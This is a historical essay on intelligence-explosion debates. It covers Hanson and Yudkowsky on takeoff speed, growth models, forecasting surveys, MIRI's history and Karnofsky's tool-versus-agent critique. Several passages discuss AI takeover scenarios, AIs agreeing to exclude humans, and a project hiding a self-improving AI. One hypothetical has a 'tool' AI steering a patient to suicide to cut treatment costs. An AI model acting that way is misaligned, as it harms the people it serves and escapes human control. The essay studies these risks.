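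Yudkowsky had a second argument that still applies after this change. Even if AIs shared every improvement with one another, biological brains couldn't install any of them, so humanity would be like a country unable to adopt new technology. The AIs would then have no economic reason to keep people around. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would endanger these institutions if they turned on humans. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree to exclude humans, who would be slow and defenceless by comparison. Neither could point to a case in which one group in an economy thought thousands of times faster than another.

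### A few deep insights or many small ones

Near the end of the exchange, Hanson traced the disagreement to the relative importance of "architecture", the basic design of a mind, and "content", the many separate things it knows. If progress comes mostly from content, developers can accumulate it gradually and share it. One project could race ahead only if a few discoveries about architecture made an enormous difference and that project could find them in quick succession.

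Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which would double a system's power and so help it find the next one. Together they would multiply its power about a million times, which he thought was nowhere near enough. As a round figure, he took humanity as a whole to be ten billion times as capable as one person. An AI that began at the level of one person would therefore need about 33 doublings to match humanity, and Hanson assumed that it would start well below that level. Yudkowsky expected programmers to bring an AI to a critical point over some years. It would then improve itself by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it could invent advanced nanotechnology, and would gain the rest of its power afterwards. His route needs fewer insights because new machinery would supply much of the power, but it works only if the machinery is quick to invent and build.

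In a 2010 post that the book also includes, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. A complete theory of cities would be valuable because its owners could design a better city, use the profits to improve the theory, and so on. Nobody worries about this happening, because a good city depends on getting many details right. Hanson thought minds also had so many interdependent parts that nobody would ever know enough to redesign one all at once.

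Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about Cyc, a project to give a computer common-sense knowledge. Hanson admired its size and scope, and thought any serious attempt at AI might want to import its contents. Yudkowsky said that Cyc had almost no knowledge, only English words that its programmers had attached to symbols, and that he would not fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the moon. He thought intelligence was the ability to learn, which came from architecture.

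Yudkowsky's best evidence was a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human DNA and have similar brain anatomy. A human brain is only about four times as large, but no group of four chimpanzees can do the work of one person, so small differences in design seem to have made a huge difference in ability. He also argued that evolutionary advances had not become steadily harder, even though evolution cannot plan or understand what it is doing. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into modern humans as *Homo habilis* took to evolve into *Homo erectus*.

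This is some evidence against the 2 percent case, at least up to the human level. It is weaker evidence about whether there are a few deep insights to find. The human and chimpanzee lines separated millions of years ago, and Yudkowsky admitted that this left time for many separate adaptations to add up. Much of the difference in what the two species can do may also come from language, which lets people build on others' discoveries. If so, the difference supports Hanson's view that communities produce most progress.

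Yudkowsky thought an AI could go well past the human level just by correcting the visible flaws in human thought. Scientists spend most of their time on false leads and bad ideas, and he estimated that removing this waste would make the thinking part of research at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. An AI would have to know how to remove the flaws without breaking anything that depends on them.

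### Would it stall or explode?

Yudkowsky also had a general argument against a smooth takeoff. In his account, natural selection had built human brains at a roughly steady or slightly accelerating pace. Those brains then changed little while the knowledge they produced grew exponentially or faster. A self-improving AI would differ because it would use what it learned to change how it learned.

He compared this to owning a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, but if the owner reinvests it, the total grows exponentially. In the same way, a process that already grows exponentially should grow much faster once its results feed back into it. Self-improvement could also stop almost at once. A program that makes other programs run faster can be applied to itself, but it gains perhaps 50 percent in speed and then never improves again. EURISKO, Lenat's program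 that revised its own rules, made some useful changes before its progress stalled.

Yudkowsky concluded, as he had in 1998, that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he called this the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". Of the three cases, this is the one in which the work rises by almost exactly 1 percent a step.

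Hanson answered that economies already contain many such feedback loops, with dozens of factors speeding one another up, and that the usual result is still exponential growth, with rare jumps to a higher rate. Anyone can build a model in which growth goes to infinity by choosing two factors that help each other and ignoring everything that slows them down. This weakens the claim that steady growth needs a coincidence, because whole economies have grown steadily for long periods. Yudkowsky could reply that brains had not changed during those periods, and that nobody had observed an economy in which they did.

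Hanson distrusted ideas that nobody had tested on familiar cases, so he tested Yudkowsky's account against history and found that it fit badly. If changes in how minds work cause the largest jumps in growth, writing and scientific thinking should have caused farming and industry. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth rates so directly, since many steps lie between a better way of searching for ideas and a larger harvest. He then asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas already tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

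Yudkowsky had a separate reason to expect a takeoff to last less than a week. A processor that performs two billion operations a second completes about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He saw no particular reason for the number of operations a takeoff requires to fall between those two figures. A takeoff should therefore take less than a week or more than a century, and a project that needed a century would lose to a faster one.

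This argument counts only time spent thinking. If the AI has to wait for a factory, an experiment or a delivery, those delays limit how fast it can improve, and many of them last months or years. Yudkowsky's case didn't depend on the figure, and he said that a takeoff of two years would matter just as much. Hanson pointed out that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years.

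Yudkowsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that researchers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to improve itself. He wrote that this "would count as a hit against me to some degree". He ruled out the possibility that researchers would push an AI well beyond the cleverest humans without an intelligence explosion.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his mind on the main point. Hanson wanted evidence of a dense series of powerful insights and had seen only variations on a few old designs. Yudkowsky couldn't believe in a future where minds became cheaper and more numerous but nobody redesigned them. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. In a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the problem as one about returns on investment: how much extra thinking power a mind gains by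 using its thinking to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its assumptions about these returns, so that people could check which ones history rules out.

### Returns when machines do the research

Economists have since written down such assumptions. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reviewed their models and criticised a basic feature of them. The usual starting point is an equation for some measure of an AI's ability, *A*, in which

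rate of increase of *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*.

The exponent *r* determines the shape of *A*'s growth curve, and the constant *k* determines how fast *A* moves along it. *A* grows in a straight line when *r* is 0 (the 2 percent case) and exponentially when *r* is 1 (the 1 percent case). When *r* is greater than 1, as in the equal-work case, where it is 2, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date.

To estimate *r*, several recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain technological progress:

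rate of increase of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive, growth is slower than exponential, as Hanson argued in 1998.

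Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, and *A* is how efficiently it uses them. Doubling *A* doubles the amount of research labour, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the exponent becomes

*r* = 1 + λ − β.

Growth now becomes explosive if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, *r* is 0.5 with human researchers and 1.3 with AI researchers. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, but growth is slower than exponential with human researchers and explosive with AI researchers. Yudkowsky was therefore right that having AI do the research can change the shape of the growth curve. Hanson was also right that diminishing returns can prevent an explosion, since *r* stays below 1 whenever β is greater than λ.

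Ord noted that this model describes gains in efficiency, not intelligence. Minds of the same quality do ever more research, as in More's picture of millions of fast, human-like thinkers. The AIs could also use their time to make themselves smarter, so Ord treated the model as something of a lower limit on what might happen.

### How long one cycle takes

Ord mainly objected that these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, people or machines have to design, build or train each new system before it can help with the next. He called the time for each cycle the generation time. It can be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a new way of training one, or decades for a new method of making chips.

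If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, so ability can't reach infinity by any date, however much each cycle adds. Ability can reach infinity only if the cycles shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example of two years, one year, six months and so on. If instead the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit. When the cycles do shrink fast enough, ability can reach infinity even if each cycle adds only a fixed amount.

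Moravec had found much the same threshold by 2003. Growth does not run away if the tenth generation of machines is only 10 times as fast as the first and the hundredth only 100 times as fast, but it does if the tenth is 100 times as fast and the hundredth 10,000 times. Kurzweil preferred his own curve, which never reaches infinity, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

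Ord thought it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times close to zero. He thought growth could plausibly speed up as machines took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. This looks more like More's surge than Yudkowsky's explosion. It also gives a reason to expect exponential growth without passing through Yudkowsky's keyhole, because a minimum generation time can turn runaway growth into exponential growth. Each generation would still have to produce the same percentage gain, however, and Ord didn't claim to know that it would.

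A smooth exponential can still be extremely fast. In the equal-work case, if the first step takes a month and no step can take less than a day, the steps reach that minimum after about eight years. If each step still adds 1 percent, speed then doubles every 70 days and rises about 38-fold in a year. If each day's step adds 10 percent instead, speed multiplies more than a thousand trillion times in a year. Ord's argument rules out a vertical asymptote if cycles have a minimum length, but whether people would experience a hard or a soft takeoff depends on how long that minimum is. The experiments and slow institutions that More pointed to are the right kind of obstacle, but he never estimated how long they would delay each round of improvement.

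Early measurements are unlikely to show how fast self-improvement will eventually go. Ord showed that growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is faster than exponential, yet would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Growth can also slow down after looking explosive, or speed up after looking modest. Near the boundary between growth that would reach infinity and growth that wouldn't, rough measures of intelligence can't distinguish the two. Ord suggested that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

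How fast progress appears also depends on how it is measured. Ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen roughly exponentially. Another common measure is the length of task an AI can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would need. This could in theory rise to infinity just because the AI had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, and the AI might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas.

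Developers already use AI to write code for new systems and to run experiments that improve them. So far this resembles the path Yudkowsky thought possible but unlikely, in which researchers drive progress and AI does part of the work. This doesn't yet test his prediction about what happens when an AI can do all the research itself.

A gradual speed-up also does not guarantee the outcome Hanson expected, in which the economy advances together. Ord gave the example of AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so each year brings a decade of progress at today's rate. A company six months ahead of its rival would then be five years ahead by today's standards, without any sudden leap or deep insight. Leaks and copying would narrow the gap, but they would have to work ten times as fast as they do now to keep it to six months of progress at today's rate.

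## How many believed it, and how their dates have fared

Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Muehlhauser wrote at length about the singularity, but thousands of others who followed the same email lists and blogs wrote little or nothing. The surviving archives and a few surveys give some idea of how typical the well-known writers' responses were.

### What people left behind

The archive of the Extropians list is the largest record. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on LessWrong, introduces a website that at first held about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people, written over roughly eight years. Its builder later added the successor list, whose archive starts about a year and a half after the first one stops. The site now holds 256,000 messages spanning twenty years. Visitors can follow a thread, filter by topic or read everything one person wrote.

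These messages are valuable because their writers didn't know how things would turn out. They let readers check Yudkowsky's 2008 memories against what he wrote in 2000, for example. They are much less useful for measuring how common a belief was. A subscriber who found the singularity silly had little reason to say so every week, and a count of messages containing the word "singularity" would not distinguish Hanson's complaints from Yudkowsky's enthusiasm.

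In August 2001 a subscriber, Josh Cahoon, asked how many people on the list felt they had come up with the idea on their own, as he did. Clemmensen replied that he had read science fiction since about 1960, when he was ten, and that most of its writers had missed the computer revolution and therefore the most likely path to a singularity. A thread like this can show how believers came across the idea, but people who had read Vinge and been unimpressed had no such story to tell and had probably never joined the list.

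Memoirs distort the picture even more. Suppose 1,000 people read Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion and ten change careers because of it. If half of those ten later write about reading it, and only one in a hundred of the others does, there will be about fifteen accounts, a third of them from 1 percent of the readers.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys reach some of the less vocal people. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*, described World Transhumanist Association surveys from 2004 and 2005 that drew more than 1,100 responses. He listed the ten statements with the most agreement. For example, 92 percent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 78 percent would consider copying their minds into computers if they had no other way to stay conscious. None of the ten mentions a singularity. The tenth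 had 76 percent support, so if the association asked about a singularity, no more than 76 percent agreed.

Later surveys had more direct questions. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008) reported on the association's 2007 survey. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published the results of a survey by Terasem, another transhumanist group, and *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes 2013) described a survey of the IEET's own audience. LessWrong's *2011 Survey Results* also gives the median from 2009. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* covers an informal online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein.

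| Year | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 888 "friends" of Klein | When will AI surpass human-level intelligence? | About half said before 2050 |
| 2007 | World Transhumanist Association members | Will emerging technologies cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040"? | Almost a third said yes |
| 2009 | Fewer than 200 LessWrong readers | When will the singularity occur? | Median 2067 |
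| 2011 | 1,090 LessWrong readers | When will the singularity occur? | Median 2080, with the middle half between 2050 and 2150 |
| 2012 | 818 people, for Terasem | What do you predict in the next 50 to 100 years? | 56.5 percent chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity" |
| 2013 | IEET's audience | Will there be an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050? | 52 percent of those who supported singularitarianism said yes, and 31 percent of the others |

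All these people chose to take part, and Reynolds and Hughes gave no sample sizes for the 2007 and 2013 surveys. The wording also matters. Terasem's respondents picked one future from a short list and had up to a century for it to happen, which probably helps explain why a majority chose the singularity. Reynolds took "cataclysmic" to mean harmful and concluded that many transhumanists were happy to promote a disaster, but some members may have thought it meant only very large.

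In the 2013 survey, the label "singularitarian" was a weak guide to what a person expected. Nearly half of the supporters of singularitarianism did not expect an abrupt change by 2050, while almost a third of non-supporters did. Hughes admitted that it wasn't clear what the supporters had in mind. A third of the transhumanists surveyed were hostile or indifferent to the idea.

LessWrong asked survey respondents for the year that the singularity was equally likely to fall before or after, and told those who never expected one to leave the answer blank, so the median leaves out the firmest sceptics. Even so, the median answer in 2011 was as late as 2080, when the median respondent, then 25, would be 94. This does not fit some critics' suspicion that believers place the singularity just in time to save their own lives.

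Few of these readers had reorganised their lives as Muehlhauser did. Only 43 of the 1,090 worked in AI, and some of them had presumably chosen the field for other reasons. When asked which catastrophe they feared most, 16.5 percent named unfriendly AI and 17.8 percent named an engineered pandemic.

One reader analysed 822 of the responses and found that people with closer ties to LessWrong gave earlier dates and were more likely to fear AI more than any other risk. Either the community persuaded its members, or people who already believed in a singularity stayed longer. The best-known writers had the closest ties, so they probably expected the singularity sooner than most of their readers.

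AI specialists of the time gave earlier dates than LessWrong's readers, though for a different event, human-level AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) compares a dozen surveys about it. In those from 2009 to 2013, respondents' median year for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. Many respondents worked on general AI or attended conferences about it, so they were probably more optimistic than the field as a whole. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists was less optimistic than the field's reputation would suggest. Just under a third expected human-level AI by 1992, nearly another third by 2022, and the rest later.

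### The dates so far

Good had guessed 1978, and later thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000, so he was wrong both times. The later forecasts stand as follows in December 2026:

| Forecast | Expected date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Undecided, with four years left |
| Yudkowsky (1998): the singularity | 2005 to 2030 | Undecided, with four years left |
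| Clemmensen (2001): the singularity | Almost certainly before 2015 | Wrong |
| Hanson (1998): an economy capable of explosive growth | About 2150 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil (2002): a machine that passes for human in conversation | By 2029 | Depends on how hard the test is |
| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity | About 2045 | Undecided |

The table omits Yudkowsky's "Singularity 2005" and his later date of 2010 because they were targets rather than forecasts. A missed target means that the plan failed or that nobody carried it out, and Yudkowsky dropped his plan in 2002.

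AI has become very good at mathematics and programming, and developers now use it to help build new systems. It doesn't yet surpass people in every kind of intellectual work.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 10 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before, so researchers might give an even earlier date if asked now.

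Such dates also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, the estimated chance that machines could take over every occupation reached 50 percent only in 2116. AI Impacts describes a similar gap in a 2016 survey, in which machine-learning researchers gave a median of at least 2056 when asked about tasks and at least 2106 when asked about occupations.

**Clemmensen** is the only one of the five whose forecast has clearly failed. Neither the singularity nor the catastrophe that he thought could prevent it had come by 2020. If "almost certainly" meant 95 percent, he gave a 5 percent chance to what happened by 2015. A subscriber who had put the singularity at 10 percent would have given that outcome a 90 percent chance, so the outcome favours the subscriber's forecast by 18 to 1. The failure counts against Clemmensen's belief that a singularity could already "arrive essentially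 at any time" in 1995, as though nothing important remained to be invented, but it doesn't show that machines can't improve themselves.

In a 2003 note, **Vinge** wrote that he still thought 2005 to 2030 was a reasonable range for the singularity. He had allowed more time in Kelly's *Singular Visionary*, a mid-1990s interview for Wired. Asked where he would go with a return ticket through time, he chose fifty years ahead, because by then the singularity would have happened or people would know in detail why it couldn't.

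The years that have passed should lower confidence in Vinge's original range, but not to zero. Suppose someone gave it a 90 percent chance, spread evenly over its 26 years, and gave a 10 percent chance to a later date or never. After 22 years without a singularity, about 14 of the 90 points remain for the last four years, compared with 10 for later or never. On this evidence alone, the person should still be 58 percent confident that it will come by the end of 2030. A forecast based on steadily improving hardware would put more of the probability in the final years, so confidence in it would fall less. However, the researchers who gave even odds for 2047 would have thought Vinge's range more likely wrong than right.

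Vinge did better on how AI would develop. In his essay, he named two trends to watch: large software projects, and the use of ideas from biology in massively parallel computer systems. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and run on thousands of chips. His prediction of a sudden runaway remains untested.

**Yudkowsky** gave the same range as Vinge, so his prediction will be settled in the same four years. By 2008 he no longer thought anyone could predict well when AI would arrive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that the easier questions on the way to human-level AI were still unanswered. Aaronson said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or even millennia, though he allowed for surprises. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking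 his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a hundred years off and when they were five years off.

Aaronson's guess now looks much too late, at least for mathematics and programming. But in his reply, Yudkowsky also undermined his own earlier forecast by dismissing Moore's law as a guide to when AI would arrive. Vinge had based the 2005 to 2030 range largely on progress in hardware, so even if Yudkowsky's forecast comes true, he had already partly given up his reasons for it.

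Kurzweil's two dates are easy to confuse. Hughes wrote in 2007 that Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2029, but that was Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the conversation test. AI Impacts notes that people sometimes take passing the test to mean only that a machine can hold a normal conversation. Chatbots could do that years ago. If passing means that an expert can't identify the machine even after long questioning, Kurzweil's prediction has until 2029 to come true.

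Kurzweil's date of 2045 once seemed extreme, and three quarters of respondents to LessWrong's 2011 survey gave 2050 or later. It is now close to 2047, the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines that do every task better than people. But Kurzweil was predicting more than that. As Aaronson summarised his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, by about 2045 people would be able to upload their brains and live forever, which would also take great advances in neuroscience and nanotechnology. Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the software by studying the human brain, but developers produced today's systems mainly by training networks on enormous amounts of text and other data.

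**Hanson's** forecast was about the economy, and he allowed for an earlier date if a single technology could improve almost every kind of investment. Explosive growth this century would prove his date wrong, but nobody can confirm it for more than a hundred years. So far his argument about bottlenecks has held up well, since AI has improved enormously while the world economy is nowhere near doubling every two years. If machines learn to do every task better than people by about 2047 and growth follows, his date will be about a century too late, but he will still have been right about what a technology must do to cause such growth.

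A later estimate by Hanson has held up less well. AI Impacts reports that from about 2012 he informally asked around ten AI experts how far their subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. About half said between 5 and 10 percent, which at a steady pace implies at least two hundred years in total. Only one of the six who commented on the pace thought it was speeding up. Progress since then has been far too fast to fit that estimate. Hanson's method extended past progress at a constant rate, so it could not account for a new technique that helped many subfields at once.

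### Vinge on a future without a singularity

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk on what might happen if he was wrong about the singularity. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he wrote that he still considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future. He defined it as the creation of beings that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", which hasn't happened yet.

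As in 1998, he thought software was the most likely obstacle, and he now described how such a failure would unfold. Ambitious projects to use growing computer power would fail more and more spectacularly. Customers would then stop buying hardware that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down, ending Moore's law before it reached any physical limit. People would be left with superb entertainment and huge databases, but no software that could use them properly. He called this the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined ageing nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the singularity was.

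Vinge described three futures that might follow. In the first, environmental stress revives the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and a war could end civilization in an afternoon. In the second, a golden age, the population falls peacefully and everyone enjoys a high standard of living for thousands of years. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the golden age.

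According to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, his main concern was that humanity was running a single experiment on a single planet. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space, which would first require launch costs of $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram to fall at least tenfold. He also favoured research into longer lives, since people who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal reason to care what the world was like then.

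Few signs of Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams had appeared by 2026. Language models use the kind of huge data collections that he imagined lying idle, and developers want more advanced chips than manufacturers can supply. This is better evidence for his view than his predicted dates have provided so far, because he had named software as the most likely obstacle and said in advance what failure would look like. Progress could still stall before machines surpass people at everything, but it would have to be for another reason, or much later than he imagined.

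## How the responses shaped research priorities

Most people who expected a singularity changed little about their lives. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), however, founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, now called MIRI, says in its own history that they wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

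### From writing AI to teaching people to think

At first the institute's founders meant to write the AI themselves. Yudkowsky began designing a programming language called Flare, then dropped it when he decided he was solving the wrong problem. In 2002 he stopped believing he could safely build an AI first and check it later, which left the institute with a much harder task and no program to work on. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

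For several years the Singularity Institute mostly wrote and argued. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early subscriber to the Extropians list and SL4, helps explain why so much of this writing was about rationality. Yudkowsky convinced the subscriber and others that AI was dangerous by default, but few of them could do anything useful about it. They seemed to lack reasoning skill more than intelligence. After the subscriber failed at basic Bayesian reasoning in one exchange, Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem. His long series of blog essays, the Sequences, later tried to teach such skills more widely. This indirect approach did bring people to the institute, including Muehlhauser, who came through LessWrong and ended up running it.

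The institute also held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. It brought together donors, people who worried about superintelligence, and people who were eager for it. Staff told Karnofsky (2011) that the institute spent roughly $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000, between a third and a half of that income. The Summit made a small profit.

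Timelines Wiki reports that the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University. In 2013, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and made technical research, chiefly mathematics, its main work.

### Why it chose theory

In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that one of their main questions was how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code while keeping one overall goal. This is hard for an AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Before building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But if both use the same rules of proof, it would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable, which a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules out. Löb showed that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if *P* has a proof, then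 *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can already prove. The AI could check each of the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer, or it could give the successor weaker rules of proof, but then each generation would be weaker than the last.

One way to make progress was to give up certainty. At a workshop in November 2012, the mathematician Paul Christiano worked on systems that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he was still developing the idea a year later, and Yudkowsky's next job was to write down the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

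The institute chose mathematics over experiments on the AI programs of the day because of what it expected the first dangerous AI to be like. If the takeoff was hard, nobody would get a second try, and a design that behaved well while weak might behave differently once it was powerful. If the AI improved by rewriting its own code, someone had to work out beforehand what would keep its goals stable. If programmers wrote its goal down explicitly, the goal would be a mathematical object that people could prove theorems about.

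The staff had another reason to avoid building things. They wanted a Friendly AI to exist before an unfriendly one, and publishing anything that helped people build AI in general might make that less likely. Karnofsky disagreed and told them that if they really had rare insights, they could develop something harmless, such as speech recognition, and earn both money and credibility.

Two of these expectations fit today's AI poorly. Developers train the leading models on text and feedback, then test them to find out what they have made, rather than writing down the models' goals. A theorem about an explicit goal is hard to apply to a system without one. Developers also use these models to help build their successors, but the models don't improve by editing themselves line by line. The expectation of a hard takeoff is still untested. It was the strongest reason for working on theory, because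 experiments on weak systems are least useful if the step to strong ones is sudden.

### Twenty-five researchers look at the prediction

AI researchers first examined these worries as a profession in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. They talked for several months by email and phone, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

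*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It was more worried about privacy, criminal uses of AI, and liability for harm caused by autonomous systems.

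The panelists were experts, and their doubts deserve some weight, but they gave conclusions without reasons in their interim report. They didn't say which step of Good's argument fails, and some wanted more research just to define an intelligence explosion properly. They also noted that researchers in the field found its progress rather disappointing, which may explain why they felt so comfortable. Even so, the panel agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, which is close to what a safety researcher would have asked for.

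About five years later, Selman's slide deck *Intelligence Explosion* described a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers. He attributed it to machines finally starting to see and hear after more than fifty years, largely because of neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned. By his account, nobody had predicted this. The panel's confidence had therefore rested partly on a forecast of its own field that turned out wrong within a few years.

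### Karnofsky's critique

In 2007, Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Supporters of the institute kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. GiveWell (2010) agreed that AI carried enormous risks and that too many people dismissed them, but didn't see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012, Karnofsky explained why at length on LessWrong.

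Karnofsky thought that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous. He gave more than a 90 percent chance that switching one on would lead to disaster, even if the Singularity Institute had a formal argument for its safety that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked. Wei Dai had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and then find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Cryptographers can repair a broken scheme and try again, but there might be no second chance with a superintelligence.

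His best-known argument was about tools and agents. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. It has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky described a general "tool" AI in the same way:

1. Calculate which action would best achieve a given aim.
2. Explain that action to the user, with its likely consequences.

An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. He argued that as long as programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can always choose the tool, and could even use it to help design a safe agent. He complained that the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

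He also thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant or close to nonsense by the time anyone built such a machine. If, as he estimated, the theory has less than a 10 percent chance of applying at all, and an AI built on it has less than a 10 percent chance of going well, then the theory has less than a 1 percent chance of working as intended.

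Karnofsky also complained that few impressive people had endorsed the institute's arguments, and that its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational with few achievements to support this. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22 percent of that year's $541,080 budget. He concluded that at that point withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

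### The institute replies

Muehlhauser, by then executive director, conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

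Muehlhauser conceded less about Friendly AI. He agreed that the problem was hard, but argued that an AI built without any such effort would almost certainly be unfriendly, so even poor odds were an improvement. A 10 percent chance of survival is better than 1 percent, but the argument fails if a third option has better odds. Karnofsky's case therefore depended mainly on whether tool AI was really safer.

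Yudkowsky argued that tool AIs weren't much safer than agents. A tool has to choose what to tell people, and its choice affects what they do. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program picks the report that leads to that result at the lowest cost. It might tell the patient that death is certain and close, leading the patient to commit suicide, which ends the disease without any spending on treatment. Asking for a plan that people can check doesn't solve the problem either, because the most valuable plans may be ones they can't check, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer.

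Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, had made a simpler objection in a published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He argued that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by adding a short program that keeps asking it what to do next and then does it. Karnofsky thought that no reasonable person would be tempted to hook up Google Maps to drive a car. In the 2012 comments, a system administrator said that automation normally did turn tools into agents, because once a program answers questions reliably, its owner finds it tedious to approve every step and lets it act alone.

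The administrator's comment has proved the most accurate. Language models began as programs that answered questions, which seemed to support Karnofsky's view. Companies then connected them to browsers and computers and sold them as agents. Karnofsky's doubts about Friendly AI theory have also held up well, since developers have made little use of the institute's mathematics in building or testing these models.

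### Oxford and DeepMind

Bostrom took the same concerns into a university when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers concentrated on AI for much of 2012. The institute shared people and ideas with the Singularity Institute. Daniel Dewey, for example, was a research associate there before Oxford hired him, and he later worked on AI grants for one of the largest funders in the field. Bostrom thought it useful to have one group inside academia, which could get the attention of professors and policymakers, and one outside, which could hire people without the usual qualifications.

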